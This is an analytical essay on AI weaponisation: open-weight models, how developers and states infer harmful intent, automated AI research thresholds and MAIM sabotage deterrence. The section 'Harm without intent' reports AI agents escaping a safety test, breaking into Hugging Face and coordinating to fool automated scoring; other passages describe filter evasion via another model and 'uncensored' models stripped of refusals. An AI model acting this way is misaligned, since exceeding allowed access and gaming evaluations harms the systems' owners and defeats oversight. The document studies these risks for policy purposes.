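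That estimate seems too confident. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with leading models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices with the internet. Aum's members included trained scientists, who might have used good advice better than those novices did, but nobody knows how much better.

Cyberattacks depend almost entirely on expertise. An attacker needs a computer but no laboratory, and can find out within minutes whether an attempt worked. An open-weight model that is equally good at physics, biology and hacking would therefore add most to the danger from hackers and least to the danger from would-be bomb-makers who have no uranium.

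### Chinese models in American companies

American companies have adopted open-weight models for reasons unrelated to weapons. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), published in Lawfare, an American publication on national security, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models. In August 2026, 60 percent of the tokens in American requests through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The figures don't include models that companies download and run on their own machines.

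On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two committees of the House of Representatives, published the results of a seven-month investigation into Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Anysphere had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

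The chairmen compare this with the spread of equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. They expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contracts. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also want a national programme to develop American open-weight models. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

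Much of the chairmen's concern is commercial dependence on China, which is a different problem from weaponisation. Uren finds their account of the security risks to companies "a bit handwavy", since any AI system may have flaws that ordinary tests miss. DoorDash, which uses a Chinese model to answer customers, told them that it treats the models' output as untrusted. This kind of use is not evidence that anyone is building a weapon.

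The chairmen's stronger evidence is a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that somebody breached several of them within days, in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is a real case of an open model helping with a crime, but a criminal might have managed similar attacks with older tools, and it is unclear from this case how much the model added.

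### The case for openness

AISI points out that open-weight models let users keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and rely on it without fear that the supplier will change or discontinue it. Some kinds of safety research, including AISI's own, also require access to weights. In a July 2026 letter released by the House Homeland Security Committee, Garbarino and Moolenaar accepted that American companies had practical reasons to use Chinese models, including less reliance on a small number of suppliers.

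Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A small hospital may never qualify for the vetted programmes that gave large organisations early access to Mythos Preview, so an open model may be the best defensive tool it can get.

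Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web quotes, thinks Delangue overstates this, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He wants developers to withhold dangerous capabilities. His objection is convincing for cyberattacks today, because a hospital can have an excellent tool for finding flaws and still lack the staff to fix them. It doesn't apply to most of what open models do, and a model without dangerous skills could offer companies nearly all the same benefits.

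Releasing models openly also spreads power. If the best models stay inside a few American companies, outsiders depend on those companies to restrain themselves and on the US government to supervise them. Someone who worries more about one group gaining decisive power than about terrorism could reasonably prefer a world with many strong open models, although a large state would still have far more chips to run them on.

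### Release as a warning sign

The release of a model's weights is an unusually easy milestone to observe because it happens in public on a known date, and anyone can then test the model without the developer's permission. Theft of the weights, or a private transfer from a company to its own government, is much harder to detect.

A lone attacker without the resources to build a model nearly always needs access to someone else's, so some form of access is close to a necessary step for weapons assistance. The model need not have open weights, since an attacker might misuse a public service. An army can skip this step by training its own targeting model, and a state seeking decisive power would keep its best model secret.

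The delay also gives defenders a warning. If a closed model shows a dangerous cyber skill in April, officials can expect an open-weight model to match it by about the end of the year, so they know roughly how long they have to repair the most important systems. If they waited for the open release, they would have hardly any time. For biological weapons, even the full delay is much too short, because defences take years to build. Software repairs can also expose users until they install the update, as Epoch's Firefox test showed.

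Officials have to act before a release because they can't undo one. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 agreement, and it could dilute what it has now. A developer can delete its own copy of a published model, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep and share them. Khawam (2026) therefore argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary cyber-risk reviews, held before some closed models are released, do not yet cover open ones.

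The danger from a published model can change long after its release, as companies repair flaws or better software gets more out of the same weights. The delay could also stop being a useful guide. Chinese companies produce most of the leading open-weight models, and the House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. If the government did so, the measured delay would lengthen while China's own abilities kept improving.

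Access is least useful as an indicator for telling dangerous users from ordinary ones. A bank's security team and a gang planning to rob the bank can download the same model, and both might ask it to look for flaws in the bank's software.

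## Can intent be observed?

The bank's security team and the gang differ in what they plan to do with the flaws they find. Intent would therefore be the best indicator of dangerous users, and new technology would not make it obsolete. But outsiders can't measure it directly, so they have to infer it from what people buy, build, write and hide. Analysts have tried to do this with nuclear programmes, and weapons law has relied on such inferences for decades.

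### Weapons that the law defines by purpose

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the *general purpose criterion*. It covers poisons not yet invented and leaves useful chemicals alone. Chlorine, which waterworks use every day, is not on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. But investigators from the treaty's enforcement body found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian government helicopter dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

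Inspectors can't observe an owner's intent directly, so they rely heavily on the condition about types and quantities. One solvent used in making ink is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Ten tonnes of it would be normal at an ink factory but would need explaining at an army barracks. The treaty also requires members to declare plants that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals, and inspectors visit to check.

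The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar rule about purpose but no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran Biopreparat, a huge secret weapons programme disguised as civilian research. A ban based on purpose has little effect if nobody can check what members are doing.

The chemical rule applies only partly to AI. The type of model sometimes indicates intent, since a model trained to find radars on destroyers has no civilian use. The number of copies does not indicate intent, because a drug company and a poisoner each need only one copy of a chemistry model.

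Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state's lawyers look at how the armed forces expect to use the weapon. They ask, for example, whether soldiers could aim it at military targets and spare civilians, and whether it would cause needless suffering. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result.

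Gupta and Reddie build their definition of weaponisation on this body of law. They contrast it with domestic statutes that define a firearm by its mechanism, as something that expels a projectile with an explosive. The law of war is concerned with effects and foreseeable use, so computer code can be a weapon, and so can a commercial product that an army adapts. They conclude that target-recognition software is a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile or in a data centre.

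That is a good reason to stop defining weapons by hardware, but it doesn't fit well with their own definition. They write that a model becomes a weapon when someone intentionally develops, modifies or deploys it for military effect, yet their definition also includes systems that are merely capable of serious harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't define weapons by capability alone, since that would include the chlorine stored at waterworks.

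Another limitation is that an Article 36 review tests whether a weapon is lawful, not whether it threatens other states. A targeting system that reliably distinguishes tanks from ambulances might pass easily and still alarm a neighbour. The fact that a review took place is more useful evidence, because a government that sends an AI system to its weapons lawyers has acknowledged that it sees the system as a weapon, though a rival would first have to learn of the review.

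### What developers see

AI companies can see what their customers are working on in a way that chemical suppliers never could, because people describe their projects to the AI. The companies have started publishing some of what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written with AI.

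The most detailed of these reports, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, a small team of freelancers used Claude, the company's model, to write software for armed drones. The software could select a target, including a person, and order detonation without human approval. The team trained it on footage of fighting in Ukraine sorted into "enemy" and "friendly", set it to spare Russian equipment, and used a point in the Donetsk region as the demonstration target. The team also tested it on real electronic components.

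All this made the software's purpose clear, but it was less clear who wanted it. Anthropic thinks the team had ties to a Russian university but was not a state body. Its members claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the group's nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, so an investigator who opened one at random would probably have found nothing suspicious.

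In a second case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau was trying to buy European sensors through China and said they were for biomedical work. The manager's emails to suppliers vaguely described the buyer as a research organisation, but briefings to a director described the same purchases as a way round European trade controls. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane by itself. It could see the deception only because the manager wrote both the emails and the briefings with Claude.

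The biological cases are much harder to judge. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such research can help vaccine developers and can also make the virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. They reached Claude through a service that disguised its users' location and used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic says it does not assert that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm.

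Hiding is weaker evidence of harmful intent than it seems, because Anthropic does not sell to the countries concerned, and a scientist there working on a vaccine would also have to hide. The link to the military institute is better evidence, though armies also pay for vaccine research.

Anthropic also points out that participants in a programme may not know its purpose. Most of Biopreparat's thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science, and some learned otherwise only after promotion. A spy who read the notebooks of those who believed this, or even questioned them under a truth drug, would have been wrongly reassured about the programme's purpose.

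### Who gets caught

Threat reports are a biased sample, because people who state their purpose are the easiest to catch. Anthropic treats open malice as a sign that someone isn't very sophisticated. It also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that technical skill no longer distinguished high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. The difference was in *orchestration*, or how well they directed AI through an operation. Orchestration is easier to observe than motive, but it doesn't establish intent, because companies that test their clients' security also orchestrate AI agents.

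A single developer may see only a fragment of a plan. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that some attackers use different companies' models at different stages of their work. The Chinese-speaking user in another of Anthropic's cases ran a private model on an internal network alongside Claude, and Anthropic would have seen none of the activity if the private model had been good enough for all of it.

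The researcher Antonia Juelich's interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and a rival faction suggest how long the delay can be. The blogger dexteringram retells one episode from her July 2026 study in *The handler was the app*. Fighters kept dying in the trenches around army bases, so a commander who had seen a film stunt asked a chatbot how to jump a motorcycle across a trench. The riders practised, and then the group took the base.

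Some questions, such as one about motorcycle jumps, wouldn't trigger any reasonable filter. Juelich says in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, that Boko Haram has used AI in its operations since 2023, including to improve bombs and learn from failed attacks. Outsiders heard this account from former members two or three years later. The interviews rely on memory and can't show how much AI helped, but they are good evidence that such use can go unnoticed for a long time.

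The same article describes a test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress. In November 2026 the office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. Nobody carried out the plans, so "viable" is a judgement. The test also shows why it is hard to infer intent from requests, because the investigators' conversations presumably looked like those of people planning a massacre.

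### Predicting the first major attack

If intent usually comes to light late, officials might instead work out in advance how an attack would happen. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for Harvard's Belfer Center. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that a disaster has occurred and ask which decisions led to it. The study examines mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, sketches two hypothetical attacks, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible.

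Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, explained the approach in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He and his co-authors count a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, figures they took from laws on advanced AI. A fixed definition makes the forecasts testable, but it leaves out the kind of gain Juelich found, where a group fights somewhat better in many smaller attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, expects AI's effect on terrorism to be cumulative rather than revolutionary. If that is right, deaths could rise for years without any one incident counting as major.

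Casper expects the first major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one. He would be wrong if it came through a well-protected closed model. He declined to predict when an attack would happen, but thought the risk would be credible within months or a year or two, if it wasn't already. He also said in October that an open model might match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas, which testers can check.

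Officials can use these forecasts to decide which models to watch, but they are little help in deciding which people to watch. The forecasts also imply that developers' logs will be least useful where Casper expects the most danger. When somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company sees the conversation, and investigators might never learn that AI was involved.

One trace remains, since people often download such models from public websites. Casper says a search of Hugging Face turns up about 15,000 "uncensored" models, which other users have modified so that they don't refuse harmful requests. He estimates that such a modification costs a few thousand dollars at most. But many people want a chatbot that doesn't lecture them, so downloading one is poor evidence of harmful intent.

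Wars are easy to observe and may be a better sign that more people want to do harm. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that more wars outside the great-power rivalries would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, especially biological terrorism. A war could help analysts decide when and where to pay closer attention, but it would not identify the individuals who intend harm.

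### What states give away

States are easier to watch than lone attackers in some ways, because an army that adopts AI has to buy equipment, train people and run tests. But states also have legitimate armies, so evidence that a model is for military use shows much less about a state's intent than it would about a student's.

Hickey (2024), a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that civilian and military uses of AI are becoming hard to tell apart. He focuses on *foundation models*, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and uses two concepts from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. *Distinguishability* is how easily other states can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. *Integration* is how deeply the civilian and military sectors have both absorbed the technology. Deep integration makes inspection risky because an inspector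 may also learn military secrets. Technologies with low distinguishability and high integration are the hardest to monitor, and Hickey thinks foundation models mostly fit that description.

He looks for differences at four points in a model's life. For each point, the table pairs civilian and military examples and lists evidence that might reveal a military purpose.

| Factor | Civilian example | Military example | What might reveal the purpose |
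|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: data, algorithms and computing power | Computing power for climate models | The same computers simulating a war | Data with no civilian use, such as labelled images of warships |
| Capabilities | Helping doctors with diagnosis | Sorting the wounded on a battlefield | Very little, since the skill is the same |
| Use cases | Planning a company's deliveries | Planning an army's supplies | Fine-tuning on military records, or connections to military software |
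| Deployment | A public chatbot with published rules | A model on a closed defence network | Defence contracts, special hardware and trials with troops |

The evidence generally improves towards the bottom of the table, but a state has less left to do by that stage. Hickey explains this through *convertibility costs*, the effort of turning a civilian system into a military one. This includes research for the new task, connecting the model to weapons, testing it in military conditions and making it work with older equipment. Slow conversion gives rivals more time to notice. General models take less effort to convert because they need less adaptation, so the more capable the civilian model, the shorter the warning.

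Procurement is often the earliest sign of intent, but it is ambiguous, and buyers can disguise it, as the Moscow manager tried to do. Published doctrine is easy to read. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, requires operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A rival can learn from it what the United States wants others to believe, and perhaps what rules its officers expect to follow, but not how a particular drone works.

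Governments evidently think such documents are worth collecting. Anthropic describes a group in China that used thirteen AI agents to gather public American military material, including contract notices, on a schedule. Hickey suggests that models could help states tell military activity from civilian by sifting evidence on this scale. Models could also produce false evidence just as easily, and he leaves open which effect will be larger.

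Data and testing can reveal more about intent. Anthropic found that the user with a private model, who was in China, had built software of about 16 modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The software ranked targets and assigned aircraft to them. Partway through the work, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and missile batteries. Anthropic concluded that the user was a defence researcher with links to a Chinese military academy.

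This is stronger evidence than a purchase order, but it doesn't show that China had decided to attack, because military planners everywhere rehearse wars their governments hope to avoid. The case also shows how fast an apparent purpose can change, since editing a list of targets turned the same software into a plan against Taiwan.

Integrating AI into weapons leaves the clearest evidence. Anthropic rated the drone team's systems by *technology readiness level*, an engineering scale that runs from one, for basic principles, to nine, for a system proven in use. Of the measures proposed for AI, this is probably the closest equivalent to an enrichment percentage for weapons integration, because it rises as a weapon nears use. However, an evaluator needs inside access to the project to assign a level, and must already know that the project is a weapon, since a medical device goes through the same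 nine levels.

### Limiting the weapon instead

States have sometimes avoided the question of intent by banning a whole class of weapon. Hickey's case study is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Inspectors had to know how far a missile could fly, which its size and test flights largely show, rather than what it was for.

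Even this required intrusive inspections. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made a banned missile and still made a permitted one with a similar first stage, so American inspectors lived beside the plant and could X-ray what left it. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile whose range exceeded the lower limit. Russia said the missile's range was just under that limit.

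Hickey's proposals include limits on specific weapon platforms, red lines for military competition and more exchange of information between states. Platform limits are closest to the INF approach and would be the easiest to verify. They would have to apply regardless of a platform's software, since an overnight update could let a permitted drone choose its own targets. The superpowers made a similar sacrifice under the INF treaty by giving up conventional missiles along with nuclear ones, but armies that depend on cheap drones are unlikely to accept such limits.

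### Harm without intent

Even perfect knowledge of people's intentions would miss accidents. According to Harvard Gazette, AI companies' escaped agents broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* reports that in the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board during a safety test, and 700 of them coordinated the attack. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted the attack, and the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it.

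An indicator of human intent can't warn of an accident, and it doesn't need to if weaponisation means that somebody chooses to do harm. Companies need other defences against accidents, starting with better containment. But accidents also make it harder for states to judge each other's intent. A government that found another country's AI agents inside its power grid would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack, and the other country would have good reason to call a real attack an accident.

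### The cost of looking

Developers can find intent in conversations only by reading them or scanning them with software. Some customers buy services under which the provider keeps no record of what they type, which a hospital might want in order to protect its patients' privacy. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service to hide its users' requests, and Anthropic now argues that detecting misuse requires keeping some data. Someone who fears government surveillance more than terrorism could reasonably disagree.

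Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about dangerous microbes and ten of them plan an attack. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Casper recommends quietly restricting users who ask more than one or two questions about biological hazards. That would be a minor nuisance for most people, but it would soon restrict microbiology students, who ask such questions routinely.

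Casper thinks a company using the best available monitors could detect nearly all harmful actions, but Anthropic, which operates such monitors, says it can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical fields with both peaceful and harmful uses. Both may be right, since Casper seems to have in mind obviously harmful requests, whereas Anthropic's difficult cases involved plausible science. For example, one researcher used Claude to catalogue venom molecules in search of painkillers, but some of the same molecules can paralyse.

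Judging by capability alone would avoid these problems, but it would treat the painkiller researcher as a weapons maker, because only evidence of purpose, however patchy, distinguishes the two. In a 30-day review of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. If even that group is mostly harmless, a rule against everyone with a capable biology model would almost entirely affect legitimate work.

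Anthropic offers its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Like the chemical treaty, this requires people to show a permitted purpose before they handle dangerous material. It should work fairly well against a lone attacker with no laboratory or employer. It would work much less well against a state, which can provide its scientists with a respectable institute and a genuine medical project.

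## Could states treat automated AI research as the line?

A state that hoped to dominate its rivals through AI would start by using AI to build better AI. The leading companies already do this, so the state could do much of its work in the open, whereas a state developing a biological weapon has to disguise the work as medicine. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the stage at which AI systems carry out the research without people is distinctive enough for rival states to forbid.

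### Sabotage as deterrence

Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), starts from states' fear that a rival will gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that such a state could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and perhaps disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not safely rely on its promise to use that power peacefully, so they would try to stop the project first. Hendrycks and Khoja think they could succeed, because the largest AI projects depend on data centres too big and hot to bury easily, chips from a fragile supply chain, and companies with remarkably lax security.

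MIRI describes the threatened attacks as a ladder running from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities, so that the other side has a chance to back down at each rung. Nuclear powers deter one another by threatening to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM states threaten to attack before the dangerous system exists. Hendrycks and Khoja compare these threats to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

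Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie the threat to an *intelligence recursion*, or "fully autonomous AI research and development". Critics had pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so it is hard to see how either could dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI researchers could turn a lead of months into an insurmountable one. Such a process would also have little human oversight, so the state might lose control of what it had built. That risk would give even its allies reason to object.

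Some analysts doubt that any lead would be decisive. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an exotic attack on its missiles would probably leave dozens of warheads able to launch. If so, the case for MAIM overstates the danger, but governments might still act on their fears.

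### When does research count as automated?

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a two-day workshop of 20 experts, defines two thresholds for automated AI research. A company crosses Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether the company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers.

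This test can be expressed as a number if we make the simplifying assumption that output is proportional to staff. Losing half the staff would then halve output, so the company crosses the threshold when its agents at least double its productivity. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, losing half of them reduces output by less than half, and the company crosses the threshold at a smaller productivity gain.

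A company crosses Threshold Two if its agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little computing power and little human help. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Little computing power means less than 100 times what the leading developers use for training at the time, which is still an enormous amount. Little human help means no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never cross this threshold, because improvements in software alone may be slow.

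For Threshold One they suggest tracking how much code the agents write by themselves, whether agents can do tasks that take a person weeks, and how helpful the technical staff find them. For Threshold Two they add the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much agents help employees, and the rate of improvement on tests of dangerous abilities. They propose no specific metric for Threshold Two, because nobody can reliably predict whether a trend will continue. They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a state that used them to decide when to bomb a data centre would be going against their stated purpose.

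### How much the agents do alone

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, the company said it had met its goal of building an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For a follow-up in November, it estimated how long a person would need for each task its researchers gave to AI agents, and how often the agents finished without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

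The average hides large differences between kinds of work.

| Task | Estimated share completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 percent |
| Answering technical questions | 72 percent |
| Launching training runs | 35 percent |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29 percent |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25 percent |

Agents are best at monitoring and explaining, and much weaker at building. They also make mistakes that take a lot of work to find. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that people may need to substantially correct work that looks finished.

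OpenAI warns that part of the rise may reflect changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). Researchers may have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would inflate the rate, or they may have become more willing to hand over harder ones, which would lower it. Researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some who worked on pre-training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

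Another of OpenAI's questions closely matches Threshold One. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the post. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold at 50 percent, so on this evidence OpenAI was just short of it in autumn 2026.

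Other estimates fall on the threshold or beyond it. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and in METR's own research, staff reported being about twice as productive. METR (2026) cites both figures but warns that such claims are very hard to interpret. Only four of the 18 people in an Anthropic survey thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months spent improving the software around it. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. From this, Thomas Kwa infers in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. The inference relies on a standard economic model, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

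Two companies may therefore have crossed Threshold One already, or neither may have. The definition is unusually clear, but it compares a company with two hypothetical versions of itself, one without agents and one with half the staff.

### A sudden bend in the record

In November 2026 OpenAI also published its record of *log-perplexity*, the logarithm of the prediction error described earlier as a possible shared measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses this record for METR. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI tested on the same text from its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

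Anyone watching for an intelligence recursion would notice that bend, but there is a more ordinary explanation. The blogger gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem in spring 2026, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and then used computing power that had built up in the meantime. Similarly, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

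This explanation seems more likely than a recursion, since people supplied nearly all the main ideas for the models concerned. The measure also misses much of what makes a model useful. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, scored almost the same because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pre-training. Since the line stayed flat while models improved a great deal, its later steepness may partly reflect where OpenAI was putting its effort. The test also uses little text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact of measurement.

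The pace has changed much less on broader measures. OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. Meanwhile, agents' working time at OpenAI rose 11-fold between May and October, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. An agent's work can take months to show up in a released model, so its full effect may not be visible yet.

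### A slope with a steep end

These records describe a gradual change. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents improving much more slowly on real work than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects "a thousand incremental steps" and uneven progress across fields. If they are right, there may be no single day when a rival could say the line had been crossed.

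But a gradual rise in automation can have abrupt effects. Suppose agents do a share s of research work almost instantly, and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes 1 / (1 − s) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50 percent, ten times at 90 percent and a hundred times at 99 percent. The calculation ignores the time that experiments spend waiting for chips, which would reduce these speeds. OpenAI's 46 percent isn't a value of s, because it covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The formula still shows why the last few percent matter so much. A four-point error in an estimate of s makes little difference to the speed at 46 percent, but at 95 percent it means the speed could be anywhere from 11 to 100 times the old pace.

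In automated research, the biggest change in speed comes at the end, where the measurements would have to be most exact. This is nearly the reverse of uranium enrichment, where most of the work comes early and an engineer can calculate what remains.

New abilities can also appear abruptly while a measure changes smoothly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that fluent conversation appeared at a log-perplexity of about 0.99, useful step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, and transformative skill in cyber security and mathematics below 0.8. Nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which level. OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year before a model at about 0.76 began to solve them in quick succession.

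Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. At the rate METR has measured since February, a developer would need less than five months to get from 0.76 to 0.70, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate. A rival state that saw every number in OpenAI's record would not know whether the next ability would be a better proof assistant or a way to disable that state's radars.

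### False alarms and missed alarms

A rival would normally see much less than that. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons why states would struggle to monitor their rivals under MAIM. Chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress, since better algorithms, model designs or uses of data can matter as much. Progress may come in spurts that end before a spy's report arrives. Many laboratories work at many sites, at least a dozen of them in the United States alone. Spying on a rival's AI is hard to tell apart from stealing it, so monitoring can itself raise tensions.

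Arnold gives examples of two ways a state could misjudge a rival's progress. In a false alarm, American intelligence sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing towards superintelligence, but China is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington sabotages the project and China retaliates. In a missed alarm, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first. Arnold cites the surprise in Washington at DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 as a sign of how easily this could happen.

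The false alarm is an argument against using chips as the line, which Hendrycks and Khoja don't propose. But a rival that can see the chips and not what they are being used for will probably judge by the chips. The missed alarm is a stronger objection, because a laboratory could fully automate its research without changing its buildings, electricity use or hardware orders.

MIRI is most worried about speed. David Abecassis, who wrote its critique, argues that a recursion could finish before anyone identified it and responded, and that states would be reacting as late as they possibly could. He also finds the proposal circular. The threat of sabotage is meant to make states accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect. It would have to threaten other targets, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unconnected with AI, and governments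 have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) think the uncertainty could cause a war. Because nobody could tell when the critical moment had come, each government would watch the other with near paranoia, which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that stops its programme to avoid sabotage loses much the same thing as a state that suffers it. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

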